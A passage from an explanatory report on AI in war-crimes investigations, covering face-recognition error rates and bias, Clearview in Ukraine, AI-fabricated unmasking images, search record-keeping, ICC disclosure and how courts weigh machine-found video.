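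| Person searched for | Searches that returned a wrong candidate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The software was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the replacement, from Idemia, can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

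Grother's figures show a similar problem for men. With one algorithm at a single threshold, false matches between men aged 20 to 35 occurred in about one in 24,000 comparisons within Eastern Europe and about one in 1,550 within West Africa. With the same settings, a team working on footage from Burkina Faso could get about fifteen times as many false matches as a team working on footage from Ukraine.

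Users may also resist a stricter threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that a higher threshold cut the share of British police searches that produced possible matches from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained, and the change was reversed.

### Blur, angle, age and beards

Blur can make a face search return strangers as well as miss the right person. Grother shows that very small faces can score highly against strangers, in one case with a picture of 32 by 24 pixels. A system that has learned from ordinary portraits may give similar embeddings to different people when it has so little detail. Lowering the threshold to make up for a blurred picture therefore adds to an existing risk of false matches. It is better to search with the sharpest frame, or not to search at all if the face is only a few pixels wide.

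Turning the head also raises both kinds of error, although modern algorithms tolerate it well. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with portraits of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search it with later photographs of himself. The 2004 portrait was the top result, with a high score, even when the later photograph showed him in full profile. The test used pictures of one cooperative man, so the result may not hold for video of someone running through smoke.

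Beards change the outline of the jaw, and similar beards may make two strangers look more alike. Newer algorithms are better at matching faces despite such changes. Grother's example is John Lennon, who was clean-shaven on the Beatles' Red Album and bearded on the Blue Album. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the pictures, which were taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match.

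Ageing reduces the accuracy of face recognition most for young people. Grother presents a test in which Clearview's 2024 algorithm missed about 22% of males and 16% of females who had been photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier. Investigators looking for abducted children or former child soldiers face this problem.

Face-recognition software may be unable to tell identical twins apart, and brothers may serve in the same unit. People can do better than software in these cases, and with faces they know well. A former neighbour may recognise a soldier from a poor picture, or notice a missing scar. People are much worse than the best algorithms at recognising strangers. Grother cites an experiment by White and colleagues in which users of face-recognition software, checking lists of eight candidates, chose wrong people and missed right ones.

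### Matching voices

Voice matching works in much the same way, with the software computing an embedding from a few seconds of speech. It can link an order given off camera to a recorded speech or interview. That makes it more useful for identifying commanders, who speak in public, than conscripts, who may have no recordings under their own names.

Gunfire, shouting and radio compression distort a voice. To check whether a match is reliable, the investigator can compare the recorded order with speech from the suspect and from, say, 50 other officers who speak the same dialect, all played through the same kind of radio. If several of them score as highly as the suspect, the match is weak evidence. Even a correct match doesn't show where the speaker was, since his voice may have come over a radio. A high score also doesn't rule out a cloned voice, because a forger would have made it resemble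 the suspect's.

### Clearview AI in Ukraine

The largest reported wartime use of face search began in March 2022, when the American company Clearview AI gave Ukraine free access to its software, which searches pictures the company has copied from the public internet. Bergengruen reports in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that by late 2023 the collection held 40 billion pictures, more than two billion of them from Russian social media. More than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using the software. The company counted at least 350,000 searches, and officials credited the software with helping to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials.

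Neither figure shows how many of these identifications anyone confirmed by other means. If only 1% were wrong, 2,300 people would be misidentified. Clearview's advertised accuracy of 99.85% can't be used to estimate these errors, because it leaves out how often the software matches strangers. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 40 billion pictures would return 40,000 wrong ones, so the system needs a far stricter threshold to be usable.

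For years, prosecutors for Crimea could not name the low-ranking members of a militia that helped Russia occupy the peninsula. Using Clearview, they identified more than 70, and the authorities arrested some of them when they entered Ukrainian territory. The prosecutors' office also says it used family photographs on Russian social media to find 198 children taken from Ukraine, and that it identified their adoptive parents. Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals* reports the border guards' claim that they identified more than 10,000 people with the software, including people who had illegally taken children to Russia.

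Ukraine also matched pictures of dead soldiers, some with closed eyes or burned faces, and put names on a public website so that families could find their relatives. A false match could lead a family to believe that a living son is dead. Tetiana Avdieieva of Digital Security Lab Ukraine objected that the authorities could later use such services to persecute activists. Several European countries have ruled Clearview's data collection illegal.

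### An SS killer in a wartime photograph

In 2025 the German historian Jürgen Matthäus identified the gunman in one of the best-known photographs of the Holocaust as Jakobus Onnen, a former teacher. The photograph shows a man in SS uniform pointing a pistol at a Jewish man kneeling beside a mass grave. The face match was the last step in the identification, according to *How AI Cracked an 84-Year WWII Mystery*.

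The photograph long known as "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa" shows a killing in Berdychiv, Ukraine, on 28 July 1941. Matthäus established the place and date after finding a negative of it in an Austrian officer's diary. When he published this in 2023, a reader wrote that the gunman might be his own wife's uncle, Onnen. The family had destroyed Onnen's letters from the front but kept photographs of him. Bellingcat volunteers compared these with the wartime picture and got a match of about 99%.

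That 99% is a score from the software, but the match is still strong evidence because the volunteers were testing one named man. If, for illustration, the family's tip had a 30% chance of being right, and the software gives such a score to 90% of true pairs and one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, the match raises the chance that the gunman was Onnen to more than 99%. In a search of 10 million people, the same software would return about 10,000 strangers. The calculation would fail if the gunman were a close relative of Onnen's, so it helps that Onnen belonged to Einsatzgruppe C, one of the mobile units that murdered Jews in Ukraine.

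Onnen was killed in combat in 1943 and will never stand trial. The victim's name remains unknown.

### People arrested because of a false match

Most documented false accusations come from ordinary policing, in which defendants can show where they were. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

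The lawsuit alleges that the department's policy already treated face matches only as leads. Departments can easily adopt such a rule and then ignore it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida treating candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman spent six months in jail, and her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence. The Innocence Project, cited in the article on Onnen, counted at least six people in the United States who had reported being falsely accused after face matches, all of them Black.

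A soldier named in an online database of war criminals has fewer ways to clear himself than a defendant in court. He may not know of the accusation, and no court may ever examine it. Investigators should therefore check for an alibi themselves, such as whether he was in hospital, on leave or in another region on the day of the alleged crime.

### Faces that a model has filled in

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old driver, in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos showed the agent in a mask. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask, and pictures of a bare-faced man in the agent's gear soon spread with the name Steve Grove.

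The name led to abuse of at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Missouri and had never been to Minnesota. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that strangers attacked him on Facebook, and that Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal.

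NPR could not establish where the name came from. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* reported that people seemed to have run the pictures through face search and got false matches, but it also suggested the newspaper publisher as a possible source of the name. Grove does resemble the man in the pictures, but the resemblance is not evidence that he was the agent, because AI generated the lower half of the face.

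The video recorded the agent's eyes, forehead and the outline of his head. Many different mouths and chins would fit these, and the mask gives almost no information about which is correct. An image model asked to remove the mask generates a face that fits the visible part and is typical of the faces it was trained on. A second attempt can produce a different face, and in one of the circulating versions the man was smiling. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that enhanced pictures may be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

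The same thing happens when a model sharpens a blurred face, but it is harder to notice because no mask visibly disappears. Combining several frames of one face is different in principle, since each frame may contain real detail that the others lack. Even then, investigators should also run the search on the original frames. If the search finds a match only with the enhanced picture, the resemblance may come from the enhancement.

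Journalists named the real agent, Jonathan Ross, without using his face. Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had said a car dragged the agent the previous June. Tuquero matched the details Vance gave to a court filing that named Ross. MPR News' *ICE officer who shot Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis has served decades* (2026) drew on records obtained by The Associated Press. Federal officials had not confirmed the name.

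### From a uniform to a unit

A patch doesn't prove which unit a person belongs to, because soldiers borrow jackets, buy surplus clothing and keep old insignia after a transfer. Armed groups also wear enemy uniforms to pass checkpoints or to shift the blame for an attack. Soldiers may also hide their affiliation, as Russian soldiers did in 2014 when they took control of Crimea without insignia. If a vision-language model describes a man as "a Russian soldier", it may be relying only on his camouflage, so the database should record "a man in camouflage of this pattern".

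To check an identification based on a uniform patch, investigators need evidence other than clothing. After Ukrainian forces retook part of the Kharkiv region in 2022, civilians helped investigators pinpoint where Russian troops had attacked an evacuation. Papers that Russian units had abandoned there contained personal details of possible perpetrators, according to IWPR's *Artificial Intelligence and War Crimes Investigations*. Prosecutors used such sources, along with AI tools and work by more than 45 non-governmental organisations, to identify about 50 potential perpetrators. The papers place a unit in an area, which narrows the search a great deal, but investigators still have to show which of its members were at the scene.

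In Bucha, near Kyiv, the security services told prosecutors which Russian units had been in the town in March 2022. Data specialists collected pictures from social media to match Russian faces to alleged crimes, and investigators then showed the pictures to residents (Black 2022, *Facial Recognition, Video Analytics, Geospatial and Other AI Techniques Aiding Ukraine's Investigations*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

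The unit records are independent of any face match, but a witness's recognition may not be. The software selected the suspect because he resembles the gunman, and the witness may be recognising only that resemblance. If the other photographs show men who look nothing like the gunman, the witness has little choice but to pick the suspect. A fairer test would put the suspect among men who resemble the gunman equally well and are known to have been elsewhere, and would be run by an officer who does not know which one is the suspect.

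### From a weapon to an army

Detectors that search an archive for munitions can identify a munition's type at best, and both sides in a war may have the same type. Russia and Ukraine both inherited Soviet rockets, and each has captured the other's tanks and put them back into use. States also sell weapons, and lose them to rebels. Even a serial number that leads to a factory and a buyer doesn't show who had the weapon on the day of the attack.

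Where an attack happened can be stronger evidence of who carried it out than the weapon used. Suppose army A holds a town, and of every 100 strikes on it, its enemy, army B, carries out 90 and army A carries out 10. Army A uses a certain rocket in 40% of its strikes and army B in only 10%. Of those 100 strikes, 9 would be army B's with this rocket and 4 would be army A's. A strike on the town with this rocket therefore has a 69% chance of being army B's, even though army A uses the rocket in a larger share of its strikes.

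Investigators also try to work out the direction of fire from the crater, the angle of a rocket stuck in the ground or footage of the launch, and compare it with where each side's launchers stood. Disagreement over such evidence can last for years, as with the 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza. To hold a state responsible for what a militia did, a lawyer must also show that the state directed or controlled it, for instance through orders, pay or supplies. If the militia and the state's army use the same type of rifle, that is only weak evidence of such direction or control.

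### Who fired, and who commanded

In the clip of the prisoner, the gunman raises his rifle and a shot sounds, but the shot may have come from someone behind the camera. Investigators can look for recoil or a flash that coincides with the sound, and the wound can indicate where the shot came from, as in the Maidan killings. If two men aimed at the prisoner, even a perfect face match doesn't show which of them killed him.

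The commander of the men in a video may have been 50 kilometres away when it was filmed. To establish command responsibility, prosecutors need to know who had effective control over the men that day and whether that person knew or had reason to know of the crimes. Orders, radio traffic and reports up the chain of command are more direct evidence of this than most video. IWPR reports that Ukrainian prosecutors use software from Palantir, whose products can map command structures, and credit it with helping to identify more than 400 suspects.

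Video can help show what a commander knew. If thirty clips show one unit beating prisoners over six months, and several were posted on the unit's own channel, its commander will find it hard to claim ignorance. A court would have to decide separately who ran the channel.

### Should a face match be only a lead?

The reasons for the restriction are the wrongful arrests and the number of false matches that searches of large databases can produce. British police treat facial recognition results as intelligence, not evidence, and require other lines of enquiry before any decision. When Ukraine adopted Clearview's tool, even the company's then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it should not be the only source of identification, according to Tech Newsday's *Ukraine Deploys Clearview AI's Facial Recognition* (2022).

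People who had no other way to identify suspects object to this restriction. Before Clearview, the Crimean prosecutors could not name the ordinary members of the militia. Ton-That told Bergengruen that a country has the fingerprints and DNA of its own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies". If a match is only a lead and no other evidence exists, the restriction may mean that nobody is held responsible for a killing on film.

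This is a strong argument for running the search, but a much weaker one for acting on the result alone. Once investigators have a name, they can use sources that were useless without it. They can check the man's unit, his posts from that month and his phone's location, or ask people who served with him. If they find nothing, they know only that he looks like the gunman, and a database of millions will nearly always contain someone who does.

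The restriction also has to apply when investigators are under pressure. Arresting a suspect who is about to leave the country can be reasonable if investigators have some corroboration and test his identity within days. If nothing confirms the name, the archive can record the gunman as person 14, with his face, the place and the date, and repeat the search when new records appear. Onnen was identified after 84 years, with the help of a letter from a relative.

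## Recording and disclosing how the search was done

Investigators who accuse someone after searching an archive may have to explain the search years later to people who had no part in it. The accused's lawyer may ask which software picked out the clip used as evidence, what else it picked out, and how much of the archive nobody watched. Investigators can answer only if they kept a record at the time.

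### What to record

Kuczyńska (2024), in *The ICC enters into the future*, endorses a test for electronic evidence under which investigators should document every action so that an independent person can repeat it and get a similar result. Naming the software used in an archive search is far from enough to meet this test.

| What to record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| A dated list of the files in the archive, including those the software could not open | Tell a video that the search missed from one that it never covered |
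| Every processing step, such as frame sampling, resizing, transcription and filters | Work out whether the software had a usable picture of the object |
| The model, its exact version and its settings | Run it again |
| Search terms and prompts, word for word | Test whether a different wording gives different results |
| The threshold, with the date of and reason for any change | See whether someone adjusted it to suit a theory |
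| The score of every video, flagged or not | Work out the results at another threshold |
| All hits, including the rejected ones | Look for mistaken rejections and for other useful footage |
| Each reviewer's decision, and what the reviewer knew beforehand | Judge whether the software's label influenced the reviewer |
| Estimates of the errors, and how the investigators made them | Judge what an empty result means |

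The list of files searched matters because archives keep growing. Suppose investigators search a million videos in March, and in September a defence expert repeats the search and gets 40 extra hits. With the March list, the expert can tell whether those 40 videos were added later or the first search missed them.

Storing the scores of a million unflagged videos takes only about 152 megabytes, at 38 frames per video and four bytes per score. An expert with these scores can calculate how many more hits a lower threshold would have returned, even without the model.

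Investigators should also keep a record of the searches they tried and dropped. Someone who types ten descriptions of a shooting and uses only the one whose results best fit their suspicion has shaped the case, even if the software worked perfectly each time.

Rejected hits can contain evidence on a different question. A reviewer looking for bomb casings may correctly reject a clip of a drainpipe, but the same clip may show that the accused was across town at the time of the crime.

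### A sample entry

This entry is invented. It covers one hit from a search of a million videos.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Video | No. 0618224, 2 min 31 s, copied from Telegram on 14 March 2023 |
| File | Hash computed on 14 March 2023; same hash on 9 February 2026 |
| Archive searched | File list of 9 February 2026: 1,000,000 videos, plus 4,212 that would not open |
| Purpose | Find casings of air-dropped cluster bombs |
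| Processing | One frame every 4 seconds (38 frames), 1,280 pixels wide, no filter for dark footage |
| Detector | Casing detector 2.3, copy and hash on file; threshold 0.40 |
| Scores | 0.62 at 1 min 8 s; no other frame above 0.21 |
| General model | Dated version on file. Question, put three times: "Is there a metal cylinder on the ground?" Answers: yes, no, yes |
| Reviewer A, 11 February | Before seeing the software's label: "Grey tube by a wall, one end open. Can't tell." |
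| Reviewer B, 12 February | Before seeing the software's label: "Drainpipe." Rejected |
| Munitions specialist, 16 February | Watched 1:04 to 1:12 frame by frame. Confirmed as a casing, type unknown |
| Place, date and attacker | Not established |
| Errors in the whole search | 10,890 hits, 880 confirmed. No relevant video in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones, so up to about 990 may remain |

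A defence expert can see from this entry that the hit rested on one frame, that the general model's answers were inconsistent, and that a specialist overruled a reviewer. These facts don't make the clip unusable, but they show the expert where to begin, probably by giving the same eight seconds to another munitions specialist. The line on place, date and attacker is just as important, because it keeps later readers from taking "confirmed" to mean "verified".

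### The Berkeley Protocol and what it leaves out

The best-known standard for this kind of work is the *Berkeley Protocol*, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first published in 2020. It covers how investigators should search online and then assess, collect, preserve, verify and analyse what they find, documenting their work along the way. Verification covers an item's source, the file's technical features and the content of the picture.

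Rewald, Simon and colleagues write in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* that the core of the Protocol is still highly relevant to evidence affected by AI, particularly its emphasis on corroboration, a sceptical mindset and an unbroken chain of custody from the moment of collection. But they find that it does not address algorithmic bias or how transparent investigators must be about conclusions they reached with AI.

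The chain of custody shows the limits of the Protocol for archive searches, because it does not record why investigators picked a particular video out of a million that the archive had already collected. A team could compute every hash, save every web page and log every copy without recording its threshold or the 10,000 hits that its reviewers rejected.

Rewald and colleagues also point out that the Protocol's approach to verification assumes a human source and a real event behind every recording. If someone used AI to make or alter material before investigators collected it, Rewald and colleagues suggest recording a "chain of generation" as well, listing the model, prompts and training data. Investigators can rarely get these details from an anonymous uploader, but they can easily record them for any enhancement they do themselves.

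Some groups have written stricter procedures for evidence that may go to court. Bellingcat and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN) ran a joint unit whose investigators had legal training and worked separately from Bellingcat's journalists. The unit published its method in December 2022, according to Bellingcat and GLAN's *The Justice & Accountability Unit*. It also wrote a separate methodology for the data it gave Ukrainian prosecutors on more than 240 incidents connected with the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam. The unit closed in July 2025, so a lawyer who later questions one of those incidents will depend heavily on what its staff wrote down.

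### Emergency guidance from the Fénix Foundation

Rewald and two co-authors co-founded the Fénix Foundation, which is drafting guidance on AI and evidence with the Starling Lab for Data Integrity, where Simon directs the law programme. In July 2025 the two organisations brought lawyers and technologists together in The Hague to agree on something investigators could use immediately, before formal standards catch up.

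The guidance uses the term "AI-affected evidence" for three kinds of material. AI-generated evidence is entirely artificial, AI-modified evidence is a real recording that software has altered, and AI-surfaced evidence is material that investigators found or collected with AI tools. An unaltered phone video that a detector picked out of an archive therefore counts as AI-affected. Rewald and colleagues defend the shared term because all three kinds raise some of the same questions. However, a lawyer could use the term to make an authentic video sound like a deepfake.

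The draft has eight principles. Four adapt existing rules of evidence: auditability, corroboration, provenance and the risk of prejudice. The other four are explainability, literacy, collaboration and independence, which Rewald and colleagues name but have not yet developed.

Auditability bears most directly on archive searches. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gave a clip a particular score, so Rewald and colleagues propose an "explainable-enough" standard. Investigators would record the tools they used and make the method as reproducible as the technology allows. The amount of explanation required could vary with the type of evidence and change as models become easier to interpret.

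Rewald and colleagues ask whether investigators can rely on a video if they can't explain why the software flagged it. The answer depends on what they want to prove. If reviewers have watched the clip, verified it and found other evidence of the same killing, the software only showed them where to look, as an anonymous tip would. The software's errors matter more if investigators count their hits and conclude that one army bombed 40 clinics and the other bombed two. If the software recognises clinics better in one army's territory, that comparison is wrong even when all 42 videos are genuine. Such a comparison needs separate error estimates for each territory, which would be more useful to a judge than an explanation of how the network works.

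### When a model changes or disappears

Trials for international crimes often take place years after the event, as Bellingcat and GLAN note. By then, the provider of a commercial AI model may have replaced it with a new version under the same name, changed its filters or withdrawn it. A defence expert who enters the original prompt into a later version is testing a different system from the one used in the search.

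Even an unchanged model can give different answers when a search is repeated, because many models choose their words partly at random. Investigators can measure this normal variation by running the original search twice on a sample, so that others can later tell an ordinary difference from a sign that something is wrong. Suppose the first run flags 100 out of 1,000 clips, the second flags 104, and 85 clips appear in both lists. If an expert later repeats the search and gets 83 of the original 100, the difference is about what chance would produce. If the expert gets only 40, the model, the archive or the record must have changed.

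Storing every output is the easiest precaution. The stored outputs show what the model returned at the time, and anyone can compare them with the footage. However, they can't show what the model would have returned for a sharper copy of the video or a differently worded question.

Repeating a search exactly takes a working copy of the model, which an archive can keep only if the developer has released the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The archive should store the weights with their hash, the software that runs them and the settings. Results may still differ slightly on newer hardware. The best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so an archive that uses only open models may miss videos that a stronger model would find. A sensible compromise is to use a commercial model to find leads and an open model to repeat any search that supports a claim,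 such as a count of attacks.

Investigators who have already used a commercial model can keep a test set of videos that people have checked. Suppose the old model found 132 of the 150 relevant videos in this set, and its successor finds 141, including 15 that the old model missed. The successor has then missed six that the old model found. Repeating the search with the successor won't reproduce the original results, but it may find evidence that nobody has seen, including some that helps the accused.

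### Project Harmony and OTPLink

In 2022 the Office of the Prosecutor (OTP) at the International Criminal Court (ICC) started Project Harmony, a new system for receiving, storing and analysing evidence. The ICC's *OTP Annual Report 2023* (2023) describes its three parts:

- OTPLink is a website where anyone can send material to the prosecutor, anonymously if they wish. It opened on 24 May 2023.
- eVault is cloud storage for electronic evidence, with backups and a full audit trail.
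- RelativityOne is a commercial program for reviewing and analysing large collections. The Office moved the last of its cases to it in summer 2023.

The system can automatically transcribe and translate, and can detect faces and objects. The Office said that processing video and audio, which used to take four to six weeks, might now take hours or minutes. Microsoft, Accenture and their joint venture Avanade helped build the system, and the European Union paid part of the cost.

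By 5 October 2023, OTPLink had brought in 10,528 submissions containing 44,705 files:

| Classification | Submissions |
|---|---|
| General communications | 9,687 |
| Needing further review | 693 |
| Evidence relevant to a situation | 99 |
| Requests or information under Article 15 | 48 |
| New | 1 |

Article 15 allows the prosecutor to open an investigation on the basis of information from the public. A "situation" is the court's term for a conflict or country that it is examining. Of the 10,528 submissions, 99 counted as evidence, which is fewer than 1%. More than 6,500 had nothing to do with a situation that was open at the time. Of the 3,959 that did, about one in 40 counted as evidence. The overall rate does not measure the software's accuracy, since teams of staff did the classifying and anyone can send something in. The 99 submissions had also not passed any test in court.

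Volumes have grown since. In the University of Reading's *US sanctions International Criminal Court*, published after the United States sanctioned the prosecutor in February 2025, Reading law lecturer Benjamin Thorne put the number of submissions at more than 74,000 in a year. Quick (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, refers to hundreds of thousands of digital submissions a year. Both could be right if Quick is counting files, since 74,000 submissions would contain about 314,000 files at the 2023 average of just over four files per submission.

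It is still hard to tell how much the court's cases depend on the software. Kuczyńska found the Office's public accounts too general to show whether any decision was based on AI-processed data.

The system's future is also uncertain because it relies on American companies. The five-year contract for RelativityOne began in 2022, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. After the sanctions, The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied stopping its services to the court. Staff reportedly backed up evidence in case the company had to withdraw. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German open-source package, but this does not replace the tools that search the evidence.

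The member states ended Khan's mandate in July 2026 (Laucci, 2026), and his two deputies now run the Office. One of them, Mame Mandiaye Niang, told the news agency AFP in September that the court was preparing technical alternatives (*US attacks on ICC come from 'misunderstanding'*, 2026). Search records can be lost in a move to another platform. The videos and their hashes will probably survive, but saved searches, scores and reviewers' notes may exist only in the old program's format. Regularly exporting them to plain files would protect them.

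### Disclosure when nobody has watched most of the files

Under Article 67 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the ICC, the prosecutor must disclose evidence in their possession or control that they believe tends to show the accused's innocence, reduce the accused's guilt or undermine the prosecution's evidence. Judges decide in cases of doubt. The Statute also requires the prosecutor to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally.

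Failing in this duty can stop a trial. In 2008 judges suspended the court's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, for several months because prosecutors could not disclose some 200 documents that might have helped him, which the United Nations and other sources had supplied in confidence. Those prosecutors knew what they held. After a machine search, prosecutors may hold a video that would clear the accused without anyone in the Office having opened it or knowing that it exists, so they can hardly "believe" that it helps the defence.

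Suppose the prosecution holds 2 million videos, 300 of which would help the accused commander. Software ranks the videos by how likely they are to show a unit's crimes, and staff watch the top 20,000. If the ranking is unrelated to whether a video helps the commander, staff will see about three of the 300. They may see more, because some of these videos, such as one of another unit firing the same type of rocket, will look like evidence of the crime. But a video of the commander at a wedding 60 kilometres away will rank near the bottom.

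Handing over the whole collection would formally satisfy the duty to disclose. But at two and a half minutes per video, the defence would need about 83,000 hours to watch it, or 45 working years for one person. Unwatched files may also identify witnesses, so prosecutors can't safely hand them over unchecked.

Sampling the unwatched videos doesn't help much either, because a random sample of 3,000 would include no helpful ones nearly two times in three.

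The prosecution can do better by searching for evidence that helps the defence as thoroughly as it searched for evidence that helps its own case. It could look for the commander's face in other places on the day of the crime, for other units in the town, and for weapons held by people it describes as civilians. It should record these searches in the same detail as the others. But prosecutors have to guess what would help, since only the defence knows what its case will be.

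### Unequal tools

Equality of arms is the principle that neither side in a trial should be at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. The ICC Bar Association (ICCBA), which represents defence and victims' lawyers at the court, applied it to AI in its May 2025 comments on the prosecutor's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The ICCBA's *Position Paper* asks the prosecutor to disclose the algorithms used to select evidence. It also asks the Registry, the court's administration, to help give defence and victims' lawyers equal access to tools and forensic expertise, and proposes a protocol or advisory board to vet partnerships with companies such as Microsoft.

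The paper lists evidence review, translation and the analysis of command structures among the useful applications of AI, but it declares "black box" algorithms incompatible with judicial accountability. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every modern detector and vision-language model. The Fénix approach is more workable because the defence can learn far more from the prompts, thresholds, scores and error rates than from the millions of numbers inside a network.

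De Arcos Tejerizo (2023), in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, warns that digital data often require software and expertise that international tribunals lack, and that this may lead to unequal treatment of the parties. Even with access to the software, a defence team without an analyst would struggle to notice that a face-matching threshold was too low. The prosecution has shortages too. The ICC's *OTP Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes the case managers, who help prepare disclosure to the defence, as "stretched thin".

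The prosecution argues that the tools make investigations faster and fairer. In its 2023 report, it promised less human bias and quoted a senior trial lawyer who said that AI was "no silver bullet" but would save staff time. Khan argued, in a passage that Kuczyńska quotes, that the platforms help to detect unconscious bias by showing which sources, places and languages the evidence comes from. Khan has a point, because if nine-tenths of the footage comes from one side's supporters, a chart of sources will reveal it sooner than any reviewer could. But a chart of what the prosecution holds can't show which videos the software failed to flag.

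Prosecutors can also object that publishing every search term would reveal their lines of inquiry and endanger witnesses. That risk justifies restricting who sees the record, but not withholding it entirely. Judges could give it to a defence expert bound by confidentiality, or appoint an independent expert to repeat the searches.

Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* reports that the Office published its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes in December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, the policy treats electronic information as central to investigations and commits the Office to improving its technical capacity.

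If the defence gets access to the prosecution's platform, it will need a private workspace. A log of its searches would show which alibi the defence was looking for, so the prosecution should not be able to read that log.

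## How courts judge video found by machine

Once the prosecution has disclosed a clip that a detector found in an archive, along with the record of the search, the judges decide whether to consider the clip at all, which lawyers call admission, and how much it proves, which they call weight. A court can admit a clip and then give it almost no weight. For example, judges may well admit footage of an air strike because a stallholder recognises her market in it, but the footage won't help them decide who dropped the bomb if no aircraft appears in it.

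### Admission and weight

Rules on admitting evidence matter most in jury trials, where the judge uses them to keep unreliable material from jurors who might believe it. In American federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering a recording to present only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A judge who thinks a clip is probably fake may therefore have to let the jury see it. Expert opinion faces a stricter test under Rule 702, which requires the judge to find it more likely than not that the opinion is reliable.

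Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) decide the facts themselves. The Rome Statute lets them rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence and has no separate category for video. In practice, the parties submit their evidence, and the judges apply the admissibility criteria only at the end of the trial. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), in *New evidence, new challenges*, call this a laissez-faire model. They note that nobody outside the bench learns which factors the judges find most important until the final judgment. Even then, the judges may write little about any one video because they have much else to cover.

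Late rulings on evidence cause problems for both sides in a case built on an archive search. If prosecutors submit 400 clips and the judges decide three years later that the geolocation of 150 was too weak, it may be too late to send someone to take measurements at the scene. Meanwhile, the defence must prepare to contest all 400 without knowing which ones the judges take seriously.

### Software that finds evidence and software that produces it

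When an analyst explains in court how she matched a clip to a street, the proof does not depend on the detector that first flagged the clip. The other side can question her about every step, and the clip would be equally good evidence if a volunteer had found it. Software becomes part of the proof when a party asks the court to believe something because the software produced it.

| What a party offers | What the party wants to prove | What the court has to test |
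|---|---|---|
| A flagged clip and a munitions expert who has examined it | A cluster bomb landed in this street | The clip's origin and the expert's reasons |
| The detector's label and score | The object is a cluster bomb | How often the detector is wrong on such footage |
| A face-match score | The gunman is the accused | The threshold, the database and the error rate |
| A count of confirmed hits in two territories | One army bombed more clinics | Whether the search worked equally well in both |
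| A sharpened version of the clip | The man is holding a pistol | Which details the software added |

A count of hits depends on the software even if every clip in it is genuine. The software may also have influenced an expert's opinion if she read a label such as "cluster munition, 0.9" before she watched the clip, so a lawyer should ask what she knew beforehand. If the archive recorded her first impression separately, she can answer from the record instead of from memory.

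### Video in ICC cases

The ICC has used online video since at least 2017, when it issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli. The warrant relied heavily on videos that appeared to show his involvement in unlawful killings. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict. Al-Werfalli died before he could appear in court, so no defence lawyer tested the videos.

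Prosecutors used video to show the destruction of cultural property in Mali in the case of Ahmad Al Mahdi, but he pleaded guilty in 2016, so nobody tested that footage either. These two cases show that ICC judges are willing to look at such material, but not how they would judge it if the defence contested it.

The 2024 judgment against Al Hassan, also about Mali, is more informative because the defence challenged the authenticity and integrity of some videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges still found them reliable, for four reasons that McDermott and colleagues list. A witness identified the places where some of the videos were filmed, and a geolocation expert arrived at the same likely places. Another expert used the metadata to show when the files were modified. Other videos that had been authenticated showed similar scenes.

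None of the four pieces of evidence would have been enough alone to authenticate the video. A file's modification date gives only the latest possible date for the recording, and similar scenes in other videos show that such events happened, not that this video is genuine. The agreement between the witness and the geolocation expert is stronger evidence, provided that neither relied on the other. An archive could assemble the same combination for a clip found by machine, although the witness is usually the hardest part to supply because a search returns only files.

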